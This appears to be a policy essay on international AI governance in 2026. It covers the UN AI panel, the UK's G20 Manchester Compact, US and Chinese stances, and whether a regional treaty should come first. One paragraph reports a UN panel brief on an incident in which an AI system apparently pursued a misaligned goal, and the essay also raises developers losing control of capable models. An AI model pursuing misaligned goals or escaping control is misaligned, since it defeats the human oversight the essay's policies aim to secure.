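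Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They also criticise the Convention for not specifically addressing this risk. Their argument gives diplomats a good reason to negotiate, but lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. A general duty would also give rival states no way to check each other's compliance.

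### Where global efforts stood in late 2026

The United Nations has organised evidence and discussion on AI but made no binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an independent scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for governments to act. A few days later, governments, companies and researchers were due in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting on how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

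In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Its main finding was that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, not just of how companies are run. Findings like these could persuade rivals that the race is more dangerous than they thought.

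Governments will only use the panel's work if they trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

The international network of AI safety institutes is more technical. The EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China, founded it in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, but the network has no power over developers.

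**The Manchester Compact** is the most ambitious government plan at the moment. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a compact on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
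- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would fill gaps in the Convention, which does not require developers to report incidents or admit outside auditors. But none of the four defines which models the rules would cover or gives anyone the power to stop a release. The announcement calls for an international agreement but does not specify whether it would be binding. The AI Security Institute is to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

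The G20's advantage is that the United States, China, the EU and the African Union all belong to it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The obstacles it lists are American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions within the British government and a very tight timetable.

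Brown's example shows that common rules do not always need a treaty. Regulators agreed the Basel III standards for banks without one, and countries then wrote them into national law. But Brown's colleagues had just watched their banks collapse, and no comparable disaster is pushing governments towards an AI agreement. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the UK government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If that agreement fails, the UK could be left with neither.

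### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States used its G20 presidency in 2026 to argue against global rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The next day, the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity, growth and jobs, and whose objectives members support voluntarily.

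Deccan Herald reported in November 2025 that the United States had already rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wants other countries to follow its AI policy but is divided over it. President Trump has continued to oppose global rules, most recently at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

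At the same meeting, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. China sounds more open to a global agreement than the United States, but Chinese leaders can safely call for cooperation while Washington refuses it. They have not yet had to decide whether to admit foreign inspectors.

The two governments have agreed on some narrower points. In September they decided to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Council of Europe could not have negotiated the military commitment, because its Statute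 excludes defence. But a promise about military decisions is very hard to verify from outside, and the two countries still disagree about AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set AI rules (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)). This group would be smaller than a global one but could still cover most of the leading developers. If China stayed out, however, it and the coalition would still have the same reason to race each other.

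### Does it take a crisis?

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues argued that the political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination "close to impossible" for now. The United States and China put national advantage first, international institutions cannot enforce rules, and private companies hold most of the information about what models can do. Better summits would not change these conditions, but a cross-border crisis might, because it would make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating.

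Their examples include Chernobyl, which led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis that produced Basel III. They treat COVID-19 as a warning because the global response was disjointed. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic treaty only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak and after the United States had left the negotiations.

Events since March mostly fit this argument. The incidents of July 2026 affected real organisations, and a UN brief, a US-China channel and the British plan have followed, but none of these binds a developer. A much larger accident might prompt stronger measures, but governments might also blame one another, especially if nobody could establish whose model had caused it. If a developer lost control of a sufficiently capable model, it might be too late to write the rules.

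### The case for starting in one region

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, so that governments can use them quickly after a crisis. Chatham House uses the examples of AI-enabled biological weapons and autonomous military systems to explain why improvising would probably take too long.

Chernobyl is good evidence for this advice. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it was in force by the end of October. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject in 1985, so the negotiators already had a text to work from. If the Council of Europe had a frontier protocol ready, governments could copy its incident forms, thresholds and powers of access.

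A region can also prepare such a text more easily than the whole world can because it has fewer governments to satisfy, and the Council of Europe already has shared law and monitoring bodies to build on. A Chatham House comment, republished by WiredGov as *Do AI summits work?* (2026), predicted little progress on governance at the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 and better prospects in smaller and regional gatherings. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries without a frontier developer are well placed to build the practical machinery around international agreements.

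Regional texts sometimes become global ones. Many provisions of the UN's cybercrime convention closely follow the Budapest Convention, but the UN adopted it only in December 2024, 23 years later. Russia, which had refused to join the European treaty, was the main promoter of the UN one, and human rights groups criticised its safeguards as too weak. The Council of Europe's members had supplied much of the wording but could not control how others used it.

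### The case against

A weak regional treaty could limit how strict later agreements are, because diplomats like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted. A country that wanted light duties for its developers could propose the Convention's "other appropriate measures" and call it the international standard. GPPi expects the Convention's compromises on companies and national security to weaken the treaty, but also thinks they made it more accessible to countries around the world and easier to adapt to new technology.

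General treaties have a mixed record of leading to binding limits. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, contained no binding cuts, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Climate negotiators also began with a general treaty, in 1992, yet under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country still chooses its own target. It helped the ozone negotiators that only a few companies made the chemicals and that those companies could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer substitute that offers the same commercial and military benefits.

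Regional work could also divert effort. Few officials understand frontier models well, and the UK would need many of the same people to negotiate the Manchester Compact, draft a protocol in Strasbourg and test new models. Ministers who had just signed a regional treaty might also feel less pressure to confront Washington and Beijing.

Both objections apply more strongly to another broad statement of principles than to a short technical text. Negotiating general duties again would take years and produce more wording that reluctant governments could use to avoid acting. Test methods, incident forms and inspection procedures would be useful in a regional protocol, a G20 compact or a global treaty, so writing them would be worthwhile whichever came first.
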